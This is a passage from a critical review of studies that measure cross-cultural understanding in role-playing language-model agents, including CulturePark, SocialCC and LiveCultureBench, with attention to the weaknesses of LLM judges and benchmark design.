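Li and colleagues base the design on two theories about people. According to cognitive conflict theory, people think more deeply when they meet something that contradicts their beliefs. According to social cognitive theory, as the researchers use it, people understand a point of view better by explaining and debating it. If the first theory applies to agents, those who disagree should give more reasons and qualify their positions more carefully than those who agree. If the second applies, each agent should describe the other's view more accurately at the end of the conversation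 than at the beginning.

Research on people supports the first theory only under certain conditions. Li and colleagues cite two works for it. *On the cognitive conflict as an instructional strategy for conceptual change* (Limón, 2001), a critical appraisal, discusses how hard it is to make a conflict meaningful to students, which seems to depend on factors such as their motivation, prior knowledge, values and ways of reasoning. *Cognitive conflict and goal conflict effects on task performance* (Cosier and Rose, 1977) reports an experiment on prediction, with results broadly in line with the idea that people decide better when they disagree strongly about the problem but hardly at all about what each stands to gain.

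Later findings are just as mixed. Rose and Menasco, in *When disagreement facilitates performance in judgment tasks*, report that conflict helped people adjust their judgments in some cases and not in others. De Dreu and Weingart (2003) found that disagreement about the task was associated with worse performance in work teams, though less so where it was largely separate from personal friction. *Why won't task conflict cooperate?* reviews the same literature for reasons the expected benefit so often fails to appear. Cosier and Dalton (1990), in *POSITIVE EFFECTS OF CONFLICT*, list a better understanding of other people's positions among the benefits that earlier research had reported. CulturePark's claim depends on that benefit, but the evidence for it comes from people who were free to change their minds.

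Teachers use cognitive conflict because telling students the right answer often fails to change what they think. The contradiction is supposed to make students revise a belief, but the self-calibration prompt forbids Abdul that kind of revision. He can still come up with new reasons for his answer, which is what the researchers wanted from him. But many of the conditions Limón lists, such as motivation and attitudes, have no obvious counterpart in an agent whose attitude is set by one line of its instructions.

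Testing the second theory's prediction would require measurements before and after the conversation, but Li and colleagues made only one, on the finished dialogues.

### The 80.80% figure

CulturePark drew 750 dialogues at random for each culture, 6,000 in all, and asked a GPT-4 model about passages from them: "Does the paragraph reflect cross-cultural understanding? Just answer with Yes, or No." On average, the model answered yes for 80.80% of the passages. The figure ranged from 75.68% for dialogues with Arabic delegates to 85.27% for those with Korean delegates, and the other six cultures fell between 80.14% and 81.40%.

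The question includes only one paragraph and leaves out the turn before it. Without seeing what Abdul said, the judge can tell whether Lily sounds understanding but can't check whether she has his reasons right. The question also doesn't define "cross-cultural understanding", so the judge may reasonably say yes to a speaker who explains a custom of her own, observes that cultures differ, or says "I respect your perspective" and moves on.

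The judge seems to have counted such things. Most of the cross-cultural dialogues that Li and colleagues print have four turns. The opening turn can't show understanding of a partner who hasn't spoken yet, so at most three turns in four could show it. If the judge saw every turn of dialogues like these, a ratio above 75% would have to include some opening statements. The free chat has six turns, which raises the limit to 83%, still below the Korean figure.

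In the printed dialogues, nearly all of Lily's replies begin by respecting, understanding or appreciating what Abdul thinks, but such phrases may have little to do with what he said. In a conversation about working mothers, generated without self-calibration and printed by the researchers to show why they needed that instruction, Abdul says that a mother's paid work can be good for her children because it brings financial stability and gives them a role model. Lily replies that she respects his perspective but has "a different opinion", and then agrees with him, arguing that children don't necessarily suffer when their mother works. She appears to have responded to the view one would expect from an Arab man in a dialogue about cultural differences, encouraged by a prompt that said "Diverse opinions are welcome." A judge who saw only her paragraph might well find it considerate.

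Self-calibration makes this kind of mistake harder to notice. The background text describes both characters, so the model that writes Lily's lines apparently receives Abdul's answer before he gives it. When she then describes his position correctly, she may have taken it from her instructions. The text also states that the two speakers come from different cultures, which makes Lily likely to attribute any disagreement to culture, whatever Abdul's argument was.

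Some of the dialogues offer better evidence than the ratio does. In the exchange that Li and colleagues use to illustrate their claim, Lily says she understands why people want to make their parents proud, "as they have often sacrificed a lot for their children". She goes further than saying "I respect your view" by giving a reason that Abdul would accept. But plenty of Americans would think of that reason without Abdul's help. To credit the conversation with Lily's understanding, one would have to know what she would have said about Abdul's reasons before he gave them.

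The same goes for the compromise Lily reaches later in that exchange, a balance between family expectations and personal happiness. Li and colleagues present it as a new opinion that came out of the discussion, as both theories would predict. But language models often answer questions about competing values with "find a balance", and the paper doesn't report how Lily would have answered without the discussion.

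A comparison group would have helped with most of this. The judge could have scored passages from agents that had never talked to each other, or dialogues in which Lily's replies were replaced with ones she gave to a different delegate. If the swapped replies also earned a yes four times in five, the ratio would measure tone. The figures by culture are weak evidence that it does. They are almost the same for Germans, Bengalis, Turks and Brazilians, which is more likely if one model uses the same courtesies with all of them than if Lily understands them all. The Arabic and Korean figures do differ by more than chance would explain in samples of this size, perhaps because the seed questions differed from culture to culture.

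No person checked the judge's answers either. The appendix gives the wording of the question and the results, but no human ratings to compare them with. Li and colleagues mention only one human inspection of the dialogues, a manual check that the data were safe to release. Atif and colleagues found only moderate agreement between people and their LLM judge about the values agents expressed, and whether a speaker has understood someone is, if anything, harder to judge than whether she expresses traditional values.

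### Same-culture and cross-culture pairs

Li and colleagues compared conversations between cultures with conversations inside one. They made three kinds of dialogue for Arabic culture: same culture with different genders, different cultures with the same gender, and different cultures with different genders. They fine-tuned models on 500, 750 and 1,000 samples of each kind and tested how well the models detected offensive posts and other unwanted content. The pairs that differed in both culture and gender produced the best training data. This comparison tested how useful the dialogues were for training another model, so it does not supply the missing comparison group for the claim of mutual understanding. The result would hold even if the two speakers had misunderstood each other.

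The greater variety of topics in cross-cultural conversations may come from differences of opinion rather than culture. In the published same-culture example, Wei and Lili, both Chinese, discuss making their parents proud. Their background text says that both agree with the statement and that everything they say should conform to it. They agree four times and return to filial piety in almost every turn, which Li and colleagues take as a sign that conversations within a culture cover fewer topics. But two speakers told to agree will repeat themselves whatever their culture. About a quarter of Chinese respondents in the WVS did not agree with the statement, so the researchers could easily have justified including a Chinese pair who disagreed. Such a pair would show whether a difference of opinion is enough to produce the extra variety.

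### What the data are good for

There is better evidence that CulturePark's samples are useful than that its agents understand each other. Li and colleagues used the samples to fine-tune a GPT-3.5 Turbo model for each culture, then tested the models on 41 collections of posts, almost 49,000 items, labelled for hate speech, threats, spam, bias and the like. On average, the models beat GPT-4 for five of the eight cultures and came close for the other three, although the dialogues had been written by GPT-3.5, a much weaker model than GPT-4.

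CulturePark also measures how much each refinement step contributed for four cultures. The scores below are F1 scores, which combine the share of offending posts a model catches with the share of its flags that are correct. The maximum is 1.

| Training data | Arabic | Bengali | Chinese | Portuguese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (GPT-3.5 Turbo) | 0.370 | 0.542 | 0.448 | 0.593 |
| Extracted opinions | 0.451 | 0.622 | 0.636 | 0.594 |
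| After checking against the seed | 0.486 | 0.635 | 0.678 | 0.604 |
| After removing near-duplicates | 0.514 | 0.644 | 0.692 | 0.603 |

Most of the improvement comes from the extracted opinions, and Portuguese hardly gains at all. The tests vary in how much they have to do with culture, and it isn't obvious why opinions about parents and executives should help a model recognise Chinese spam. One of the five Korean collections, CADD, consists of English posts from Reddit. The researchers also set the number of passes through the training data separately for each culture, from 2 to 12, choosing whichever number performed better. If they chose it using the test posts, their models' scores will be somewhat inflated.

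Li and colleagues tested whether the conversation adds anything that a single model couldn't supply. They gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 a survey question with its answer and asked for ten supporting reasons, then fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on the lists and tested the results for Chinese, Korean and Turkish. The models trained on dialogue did better than those trained on either set of lists. This is the best evidence that talking to Lily improves Abdul's output. However, the dialogue data had been extracted, checked and stripped of near-duplicates, and the researchers describe no such treatment for the lists. In the table above, those later steps added about six points for Arabic and Chinese, so they could account for part of the advantage.

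Even if the whole advantage came from the dialogue, the agents would not need to understand each other to produce it. Each time Lily objects, the model playing Abdul has new text to respond to, and a different input tends to produce a different output. A fixed list of objections, delivered regardless of Abdul's answers, might work just as well. The gain in diversity that Li and colleagues report could have the same explanation. They measured it against CultureLLM, their earlier method, which produces new training examples by rewording survey questions without changing their meaning, and almost any conversation would be more varied than those rewordings.

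Two further tests use Hofstede's questionnaire, the VSM 2013. The fine-tuned models' scores on its six cultural dimensions were closer to those of the countries in question than GPT-3.5's or GPT-4's were. This is evidence that training a model on survey opinions brings its answers closer to opinions in other surveys. Each model answered the questionnaire alone.

The last test involved people. Li and colleagues recruited 24 participants aged 22 to 25 to learn about a culture by chatting with a model, half of them with a CulturePark model and half with GPT-4. Afterwards the participants filled in the VSM 2013 as an exam, and the researchers measured how far the resulting scores lay from Hofstede's figures for that culture:

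distance = √Σ(d_learner − d_Hofstede)²

where the sum runs over the six dimensions. The average distance was 175.75 for those who had used the CulturePark models and 215.59 for those who had used GPT-4, and the CulturePark group did better in all six cultures. They were also more satisfied, at 4.33 out of 5 compared with 3.

With six cultures and two models, each of those comparisons is between two people and two others. The scores are also very far from Hofstede's. Two countries at opposite ends of all six scales, from 0 to 100, would be about 245 apart, but the participants who studied Bengali culture were 305 away after using the CulturePark model and 340 away after using GPT-4. With only two people per average, one unusual answer can push a score outside the 0 to 100 range. The outline that guided the chats also covered much of what the exam asked about, including whether people hesitate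 to disagree with a boss and whether having two bosses is bad. The list of cultures is uncertain too, because the sixth is Portuguese in the paper's text and Turkish in its results.

Many participants complained that GPT-4 was vague. Though the researchers had prompted it to speak as a person from the culture, it gave neutral replies, whereas the CulturePark models gave clear opinions. This difference is plausible, because those models were trained on thousands of samples in which a delegate states a firm answer and a reason for it, and the program had removed everything the other speaker said. Such a model can be a good source on Arab opinion as surveys record it, but its training included no examples of responding to someone who disagrees.

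### Training on conversations within one culture

A year later, Liu, Korhonen and Gurevych (2025), a group in Darmstadt and Cambridge, used role-played conversations between characters from the same country. *Cultural Learning-Based Culture Adaptation of Language Models* starts from the idea that people learn their culture by imitating others, by being taught, and by working out what others intend. The group had GPT-4 move everyday scenes from SOTOPIA, a test of social skill, to China, Germany, the United Kingdom, Mexico or Japan, so that a bar in London might become a teahouse in Suzhou. They also made new scenes from collections of social norms. Each character has a private goal. Llama 3.1 70B played the characters, with the country's position on Hofstede's scales and the Inglehart–Welzel map put into words such as "highly hierarchical".

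GPT-4 filtered out the poor conversations, leaving 509. A model then labelled each turn with the speaker's intent and, where it was confident, the cultural expectation behind it. Liu and colleagues trained small open models to continue the conversation from either speaker's side and to state the intent of a turn.

Unlike CulturePark, this method doesn't hand the model a survey answer to defend, which allowed Liu and colleagues to use the WVS as a test. They asked each model 44 questions about social values as 1,000 different respondents per country, and compared the spread of its answers with the real one:

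D = (1/M) Σᵢ Σₖ Pᵢ(k) · log[Pᵢ(k) / Qᵢ(k)]

Here Pᵢ(k) is the share of simulated respondents who chose answer k to question i, Qᵢ(k) is the share of real ones, and M is the number of questions. D is 0 when the two distributions are identical. The separation from the survey isn't complete, because the Inglehart–Welzel map that guided the role-play is built from WVS answers.

Training moved six of the seven models closer to the survey. The exception, Qwen2.5 7B, was already closer before training than any of the others were afterward. Llama 3.1 8B improved the most, and Liu and colleagues retrained it on other material to find out why.

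| Training data for Llama 3.1 8B | D (lower is better) | Individual answers correct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.601 | 31.6% |
| Conversations and intents | 0.511 | 39.7% |
| Conversations only | 0.570 | 34.5% |
| Intents only | 0.604 | 31.2% |
| Maths dialogues | 0.582 | 32.6% |
| Longer maths dialogues | 0.604 | 31.6% |
| Role-played talk about cultural facts | 0.613 | 31.5% |

For the maths dialogues, the researchers kept the scenes and characters but replaced what they said. In one, an architect of retirement age and a schoolboy sit in a café and work out someone's overtime pay. The maths dialogues alone lowered D by 0.019, while the real conversations lowered it by 0.031. Since joining the maths dialogues into longer ones removed the benefit, differences of about 0.02 may be mostly noise, and the effect of conversations by themselves isn't far above that. The effect of combining conversations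 and intents is well above 0.02. The combination also did best in the four smaller models on which Liu and colleagues repeated the test, although the gain was slight for the smallest Llama model. Talk about festivals and dishes had no effect, so the model doesn't seem to have lacked knowledge of a culture's customs.

Liu and colleagues call the second task "intent understanding", and their result is the most interesting hint in this literature that attention to a speaker's reasons is useful. But the model learns to reproduce another model's guess about those reasons. In one of their examples, Li Wei, a 35-year-old security guard in a Chinese shopping mall, gives a 45-year-old tourist directions to the restroom and then offers to escort him there. The label attributes the offer to the courtesy that Chinese culture expects towards an older person. But Li Wei's private goal in the scene was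 to help the man while keeping people moving through the mall. The model that wrote the labels didn't receive these goals, so Liu and colleagues could have used them to check its guesses.

Two annotators from each country judged 320 intents from 25 conversations and found about 87% of them plausible. For intents that appealed to culture, the figure was about 79%, ranging from 61% for Germany to 92% for Japan. When annotators rated whole conversations, one person could find a conversation excellent while another found it impossible in their culture. The sample is small, but CulturePark's 80.80% never had this kind of check. The results suggest that a model is less reliable when it explains a remark by the speaker's culture than when it explains it by the situation.

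## Testing understanding and respect in conversation

The CulturePark study used a model to judge whether Lily sounded understanding, but did not ask Abdul, the agent she was talking to. A better test would look for behaviour that politeness alone can't produce. If one speaker understands another's reasons, she should be able to restate them in a form he accepts, predict his view of a case neither has mentioned, and change what she says later because of what he told her.

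An agent can pass any one of these tests without following the other speaker's reasoning. It can restate reasons by copying phrases, predict correctly from a stereotype that happens to fit, or change its later turns by giving in. Passing all three without following the reasoning is much harder.

### A polite reply that misses the point

Suppose two agents playing Meera, from India, and Erik, from Norway, discuss the care of ageing parents. Meera says her mother will live with her rather than in a nursing home, because her mother has run a household for forty years and in a nursing home someone else would decide when she eats. Erik replies that he deeply respects the importance of family duty in Indian culture, that Norwegians tend to put more weight on independence, and that both attitudes come from love.

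A judge who saw only Erik's reply would probably say that it shows cross-cultural understanding, because it is warm, mentions both cultures and ranks neither above the other. But if a researcher asks Erik for Meera's reason and he answers that Indian children owe their parents care, Meera should reject the answer, because she never mentioned duty. She worries that her mother would lose her independence, which Erik took to be a Norwegian concern.

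A new case exposes the same mistake. Suppose Meera's mother says she would rather have a flat near her friends, with a nurse who visits. If Meera acted from duty, she might well object, but the reason she gave suggests that she would be pleased. Later, when Meera adds that her mother needs to be in charge of something, Erik could show he understood by asking about homes where the residents run the kitchen. If he praises family loyalty again, he hasn't taken in what she said. He might still pass a test of respect, because he treats the view he wrongly attributes to her as reasonable.

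Using agents adds a difficulty, because the model playing Meera may accept any friendly summary. To test for this, a researcher could show her several restatements, including Erik's, a stereotyped one and one from a different conversation, and ask her which one correctly states her reason.

### The ideological Turing test

The best-known test of restatement comes from politics. The economist Paul Krugman had claimed that liberals can explain what conservatives think, but that conservatives can't do the reverse. Bryan Caplan, a libertarian economist, replied in a post on Econlib (2011) that people could test such claims by experiment. In Alan Turing's original test, a machine passes if a judge who converses with it and with a human can't reliably tell them apart. In Caplan's *ideological Turing test*, a person passes by stating an opposing view as clearly and persuasively as those who hold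 it. Caplan suggested putting Krugman in a chat room with five libertarian social scientists, where libertarian readers would question all six for an hour and then vote on who was the impostor.

In this design, the judges hold the view themselves and compare the impostor with genuine believers. The comparison matters because believers reject much of what their own side says. Another post on Econlib describes a forerunner from 1972 in which hawks rejected 16 of 40 statements by doves as too extreme, but also 11 of 40 by fellow hawks.

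People are fairly good at stating their opponents' reasons. Brand, Brady and Stafford (2025), in *The ideological turing test*, asked 1,200 people in the UK from opposite sides of three divisive topics for reasons both for and against their own position. Opponents then rated the reasons, and an argument passed if they agreed with it at least as much as with arguments from their own side. Mutual understanding was high on all three topics. Participants who passed were less likely to call their opponents ignorant or immoral, so accurate restatement and respect seem to go together among people. Experimental History's *Both Democrats and Republicans can pass the Ideological Turing Test* reports a similar result from the US, where 746 readers from the two parties tried to tell real statements from faked ones, with a bonus of up to $4 for getting more of them right.

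Arguing for a view can also change the person who does it. Gamba, Romero and Schoenebeck (2025), in *The Ideological Turing Test for moderation of issue-based affective animosity*, had 203 participants argue their own side or the opposite side of a political issue, in a debate or in writing. Arguing the opposite side reduced participants' animosity and shifted their own stance. Something similar could happen to an agent, because whatever it writes becomes part of its conversation record. A researcher can avoid this by asking for the restatement in a copy of the conversation and continuing the original without it.

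So far, the test has mostly been an aspiration for language models. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) lists passing it among the behaviours the company wants from its Claude models. For the evaluation, Anthropic instead gave six models 1,350 pairs of prompts that approached a topic from opposing political sides, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded whether the two replies showed similar depth, engagement and evidence. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, Claude Opus 4.1 95% and Llama 4 Maverick 66%. Nobody from either side said whether a reply represented their view. The topics came mainly from American politics, and the models replied only once to each prompt.

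The Center for Human-Compatible AI's *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* proposes a method closer to Caplan's idea. Researchers would survey people on each side of an issue, ask whether an AI's answer includes a fair representation of their view, and choose the answer with the highest approval that all sides can reach together. The same method, applied to cultures instead of political sides, would be a good test of whether a model represents Egyptian or Norwegian views fairly. No one seems to have published a study that tries this.

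Even then, a pass would mean less for a language model than for a person. A model's training text contains arguments from every side, so it can often produce the standard case for a view without attending to any particular person. Erik, for example, could have written a good essay on filial duty in India. A test in conversation should cover the reasons this speaker gave, and it is most informative when those reasons differ from the ones her nationality would suggest.

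### Awareness, sensitivity and competence

Most cultural tests of language models have had other aims, and their names for those aims overlap. Nejadgholi, Kianpour and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Cultural Capabilities for AI Evaluation*, complain that researchers use "awareness", "sensitivity" and "competence" interchangeably. They started from three models of how people learn to deal with other cultures, one of which describes stages of growing sensitivity. They dropped whatever concerns motives and feelings, such as curiosity, and kept what an observer can see in a text. This left three capabilities:

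- *Cultural awareness* is accurate knowledge. The model describes practices correctly, doesn't invent customs and doesn't merge distinct groups.
- *Cultural sensitivity* concerns how the model's first reply frames a difference. The reply doesn't deny the difference, play it down or treat one culture as superior.
- *Cultural competence* is adaptation over several turns. The model revises its assumptions when the user reveals something new, and repairs earlier mistakes.

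In one of their examples, a pupil asks a school chatbot why some communities prefer spiritual healing to clinical treatment. A model with cultural awareness accurately describes the practices and the thinking behind them, and one with sensitivity does so without moralising. The pupil then says that her own community relies on herbal remedies and rituals, and that some people there feel modern medicine dismisses them. A competent model adopts her perspective and corrects any assumptions in its first answer that conflict with what she said, while staying accurate.

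The scheme includes respect, unlike the nine capabilities listed by Chakraborty and colleagues. It also explains why Erik's reply looks so good, since the reply shows great sensitivity. But none of the three capabilities requires the other person to accept the model's account of her reasons. Unless Meera objects, Erik has nothing to repair, and he could meet all three standards while still being wrong about her.

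Nejadgholi and colleagues note that the capabilities overlap in practice. They also note that the theories they drew on came largely from workplaces, education and postings abroad, and so describe culture from an outsider's view. Someone who wants advice about her own family needs a model that can take an insider's view.

### What a test without conversation can show

A questionnaire can test more than isolated facts. *Do Large Language Models Truly Understand Cross-cultural Differences?* (Guo, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) tests models with 4,530 questions in Chinese and Spanish, based on 210 core concepts and 15 kinds of situation, such as food festivals and art exhibitions. One concept is the Chinese *yuan*, roughly a destined bond between people. It has no Spanish equivalent, and a careless translator might render it as *destino*. The questions don't name the concept, so the model has to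 recognise it from the situation. Most are multiple choice, about a fifth are true or false, and the rest ask for short answers that experts score.

GPT-4o, the best model tested, averaged 0.41 out of 1 in Chinese and 0.40 in Spanish, hardly better than the much older GPT-3.5 Turbo at 0.38 and 0.39. DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.40 in Chinese but only 0.25 in Spanish. The smallest Llama model scored 0.04 and 0.03. Random guessing on the true-or-false questions alone would have scored about 0.10, so this model probably often failed to give a usable answer, which the scoring counts as an error.

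Guo and colleagues then gave the models either a one-sentence definition of the concept or a detailed explanation of how the cultures differ. Scores generally rose with the amount of help, and rose most for abstract subjects such as spirituality. The researchers conclude that models often have the relevant knowledge but fail to apply it. The result doesn't establish this, because a detailed explanation may supply knowledge the model never had.

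One advantage of this format is that every model answers the same questions, most of which have a fixed answer. Another is that it tests a kind of prediction, because the model must recognise an unnamed concept in a new situation. But the prediction is about a whole culture, not a person who has just explained herself. The format also has no other speaker who could reject a restatement, and no later turn in which the model could use what it has learned.

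### SocialCC: will the agent object?

A conversation can show whether an agent lacks knowledge or fails to use it, because the tester can give hints before revealing the answer. In *SocialCC* (Wu, Lian and colleagues, 2025), one agent makes a culturally inappropriate suggestion, and the other should notice. Unlike Abdul and Lily, the two agents don't defend opposed survey answers. The researchers wrote 3,060 scenarios by hand, covering 60 countries. Each scenario combines a point of etiquette or a significant date from a reference work called the Cultural Atlas with a value from the World Values Survey. They chose 24 survey questions and, for each, countries where over 80% of respondents agreed with the statement.

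In one scenario, Jim from Thailand and Sasha from Morocco plan a work schedule that also involves Mary, who is Dutch and isn't present. Only Jim, the tester, has the cultural facts in his instructions. He proposes working on 27 April, which is King's Day in the Netherlands. If Sasha agrees, he asks whether the suggestion might be unacceptable, without saying why, and explains only if she still doesn't see the problem. He then proposes overtime on the holiday, which conflicts with the value Dutch people place on leisure.

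GPT-4o was given the same facts and judged whether the tested agent noticed the problem unprompted and whether it stated the fact and the value correctly. It also scored, from 0 to 3, how well the agent reached its goal without causing offence. Wu and colleagues call unprompted noticing "cultural awareness", which is a stricter standard than awareness in the scheme of Nejadgholi and colleagues. The table gives results for eight of the 14 models, including GPT-4.1, which dates from April 2025.

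| Model | Noticed unprompted | Knew the fact | Knew the value | Behaviour (0–3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 69% | 58% | 45% | 2.16 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 68% | 53% | 41% | 2.04 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 65% | 45% | 41% | 2.02 |
| GPT-4o | 45% | 61% | 31% | 1.98 |
| Qwen3 32B | 37% | 50% | 37% | 1.96 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 32% | 45% | 29% | 1.98 |
| Mistral 7B | 30% | 20% | 24% | 1.87 |
| Llama 2 70B | 22% | 22% | 21% | 1.69 |

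GPT-4o had the most factual knowledge but often failed to use it. In one dialogue, its character agrees that lilies would be a lovely gift for a Japanese student. When the tester asks whether they suit someone from Japan, the character answers that people there may associate lilies with funerals. Because the question didn't mention this association, the answer is better evidence of unused knowledge than the gains Guo and colleagues obtained by explaining the concept.

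The Llama 3.1 models showed the reverse pattern, noticing problems more often than they could state the facts. In a scenario about a Dutch hospital patient, one of them rejects chrysanthemums because of the flowers' meaning in China, which happens to give the right answer for the Netherlands too. Wu and colleagues regard this pattern as a sign of awareness beyond knowledge, and some of it may be. But every scenario contains a planted problem, so an agent that is wary of every suggestion would also score well. Scenarios with harmless suggestions would show how often the models object when nothing is wrong.

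The value scores are harder to interpret. In four of the five dialogues the researchers print in full, the value belongs to the tested agent's own country, so the score reflects how well the agent plays its persona more than how well it understands anyone else. In a Vietnamese example, the tester says that people in Vietnam tend to trust the media and asks whether the other character does, and the character agrees. Another scenario includes the claim that people in Japan "strongly agree" with the statement about making parents proud, though only 58% agreed at all in King's College London's figures. An agent that described Japanese opinion accurately could therefore lose the point.

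The paper also defines the behaviour scale in two contradictory ways. In the text, an agent gets 1 if it pursues its goal and ignores the other culture, and 2 if it respects the culture but gives up the goal. The judge's instructions reverse these two scores. GPT-4.1 scored 1 in 42% of dialogues and 2 in only 0.3%, so its usual failure was either rudeness or an unfinished task, depending on which definition applies. The unfinished task is more likely, since the judge worked from its instructions, and the models may have behaved considerably better than Wu and colleagues suggest.

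### Constraints that emerge during the conversation

SocialCC tests adjustment only through an agent's response to a hint. *CultureConverse* (Tan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) makes adjustment the main task. A simulated user from one of ten East and Southeast Asian regions asks an assistant for practical help and reveals the relevant constraints over three to five stages. The assistant sees only the conversation, while the judge also sees the user's identity, a list of taboos and the criteria for success.

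In one example, a Malaysian Chinese father wants to reserve part of a hotel for a wedding tea ceremony. He says he will bring ritual items, and the assistant drafts a contract clause allowing them. He then points out that the assistant has overlooked fire safety, since he is bringing incense. The assistant advises him on how to raise the matter with the manager and the family elders. A more perceptive assistant would have asked what the ritual items were.

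GPT-5 mini gave the best help of the 18 models tested. The assistant in these dialogues has no cultural persona and no view of its own to defend, so the results don't carry over directly to agents such as Meera and Erik. Separating information in this way would still be useful for them. Unlike in CulturePark, a researcher could give Meera's unusual reason to the agent playing her and to the judge, but not to the agent playing Erik.

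### LiveCultureBench: a day in a simulated town

*LIVECULTUREBENCH* (Pham, Qu and colleagues, 2026) sets its conversations during an ordinary day in a simulated town. The town has homes, offices, shops, schools and other places, and 1,000 residents whose ages, jobs and nationalities follow census figures for Melbourne. In each run, one resident has a goal for the day and a list of tasks, each with a suitable place and time. The day lasts from 7:00 to 22:00. Each step usually advances the clock by half an hour, or by five minutes during a conversation, and a run has at most 30 steps. Each of the nine models tested played all 1,000 residents in turn.

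The other residents know the norms that apply to the tested resident and have instructions to tempt her into breaking them, for instance by suggesting something rude in a quiet place. A separate model, Gemini 3 Pro, checks after each step which tasks she has completed and which norms she has broken. The violation rate at a given step is

V = (1/n) Σᵢ vᵢ

where n is the number of norms that apply to her at that place, and vᵢ is 1 if she has broken norm i and 0 if she hasn't. The judge also checks whether her behaviour fits her profile, suits the place and follows from what came before.

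Pham and colleagues then compared runs by the number of cultures among the people she dealt with. Higher scores for norms mean fewer violations.

| Model | Norms, 1 culture | Norms, 4 cultures | Norms, 7 cultures | Tasks, 1 culture | Tasks, 7 cultures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.76 | 0.64 | 0.51 | 0.95 | 0.85 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.69 | 0.61 | 0.41 | 0.84 | 0.75 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.57 | 0.46 | 0.32 | 0.79 | 0.76 |
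| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.52 | 0.49 | 0.15 | 0.73 | 0.69 |
| Ministral 3 14B | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.37 | 0.88 | 0.79 |

Every model followed norms less well with seven cultures than with one, while task scores fell much less. The decline is uneven. Ministral 3 14B scored 0.16 with five cultures and 0.40 with six, which suggests that some groups contain few runs.

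The scoring applies the norms of the tested resident's own nationality, whoever she is talking to. If a Vietnamese resident sets aside a Vietnamese custom to put a Greek colleague at ease, the judge records a violation, although cultural competence may require her to do just that. Poor scores therefore don't show that the agents can't cope with people from other cultures.

Other things change along with the number of cultures. A resident who has dealt with people from seven cultures has met at least seven people, all instructed to lead her astray. The location also changes, since single-culture conversations often take place among family at home. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.78 for norms in apartments but 0.62 in offices and 0.59 in restaurants, so the setting could account for much of the decline.

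Pham and colleagues infer from the steadier task scores that agents put getting things done ahead of cultural propriety. The instructions encourage this, since they direct the tested agent to make progress towards its goal, do not list the norms, and include the line "you don't need to be polite all the time". The benchmark is more informative about whether agents keep to their personas under pressure, which the low drift rates reported by Atif and colleagues could not settle. The agents often departed from their characters' norms when others urged them to, but there were no runs without this urging, so it is unclear how many of the departures it caused.

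### When to trust an LLM judge

The conversational tests all use a model to score the dialogues, and its reliability seems to depend on how much it has to infer. For SocialCC, two graduate students with a background in social psychology labelled 450 dialogues. GPT-4o, given the relevant fact and value, matched their labels 92% of the time on whether an agent had stated the value, 88% on the fact and on unprompted noticing, and 84% on behaviour. The 92% is less impressive than it looks because, judging by the published scores, the agents in that sample stated the value in only about 30% of dialogues. A judge that always answered no would have been right about 70% of the time.

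In LiveCultureBench, Gemini 3 Pro's F1 scores against human labels were 96% for coherence, 95% for whether an action suited its setting, and 89% for norm violations. It did best on the questions that require the least cultural knowledge. About 12% of the violations it reported were not violations according to the human labels. Atif and colleagues found much weaker agreement when a judge had to infer a speaker's values from the conversation, but they used Krippendorff's alpha, which is a stricter measure than F1.

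Pham and colleagues also tried to put a limit on the judge's errors with a method called conformal prediction. The judge answers the same question repeatedly, giving its reasoning each time, until a stopping rule ends the process. The researchers set the rule using 200 human-labelled examples per task, so that at least one collected answer would match the human label with a chosen probability, such as 95%. On 200 further examples per task, the error rate stayed within the chosen limit.

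This guarantee applies to the collection, not to any single answer, and only for cases similar to the labelled ones. If the question is whether someone broke a norm, a collection containing both "yes" and "no" is certain to include the right answer but doesn't identify it. The method is most useful for flagging cases where the judge contradicts itself, which a researcher can then send to a person. Pham and colleagues say that the judge can't replace human judgment on their benchmark.

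Agreement between judges is weaker evidence than it may seem, because models that share a blind spot will make the same mistake. In Anthropic's study of political bias, Claude Sonnet 4.5 agreed with GPT-5 on 92% of cases, while human graders in a similar evaluation agreed on 85%. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* describes one such blind spot in GPT-5, which sometimes rated a pair of replies as even-handed when one of them sounded helpful and neutral but didn't engage with the request. Erik's reply to Meera has the same fault, and a judge with this blind spot would miss it.

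The human labels are also limited, because two students can't speak for the 60 countries in SocialCC. When the students agree with GPT-4o, they and the model may all be relying on an outsider's idea of what would offend someone in Morocco or Peru. In a restatement test, the person whose reasons are being restated judges whether the restatement is right. If an agent is based on a real survey respondent, a researcher could ask that respondent to judge.

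## Following a speaker's attitude through a conflict

*CC-MEDIATION* (Lee, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tries to measure whether an agent's attitude towards the other speaker changes during an argument, and whether any change lasts. SocialCC and LiveCultureBench don't record this, only whether an agent notices a problem or breaks a norm. The study has two agents playing people from different countries quarrel, brings in a third agent as a mediator, and follows the conversation to its end. Although it appeared in September 2026, the mediator models it tests date from 2024 and early 2025, so its scores are a poor guide to current models.

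### Bennett's six stages

The scale for attitudes comes from the Developmental Model of Intercultural Sensitivity, which the communication scholar Milton Bennett proposed in 1986 to help trainers plan their courses. *Minoritized multiculturals and the development of intercultural competence* calls it the most widespread model of intercultural attitudes. *Developmental Model of Intercultural Sensitivity* (Bennett, 2017) describes six stages through which people come to perceive other cultures in as much detail as their own. Lee and colleagues number them from 0 to 5. The last column gives invented examples of what Erik might say to Meera about her mother.

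| | Stage | How a person sees cultural difference | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Denial | Doesn't notice it, or thinks it irrelevant | "Where you come from has nothing to do with it." |
| 1 | Defense | As "us" against "them", with one side superior | "In Norway we look after old people properly." |
| 2 | Minimization | As a surface variation on values everyone shares | "Deep down, every old person wants her own place." |
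| 3 | Acceptance | As a real difference between equally complex ways of life | "That makes sense in your family, though I'd choose differently." |
| 4 | Adaptation | From inside the other culture as well | "If the house is hers to run, moving her out takes away her job." |
| 5 | Integration | As something to move through routinely, as part of who one is | "I've lived both ways, and I still switch between them." |

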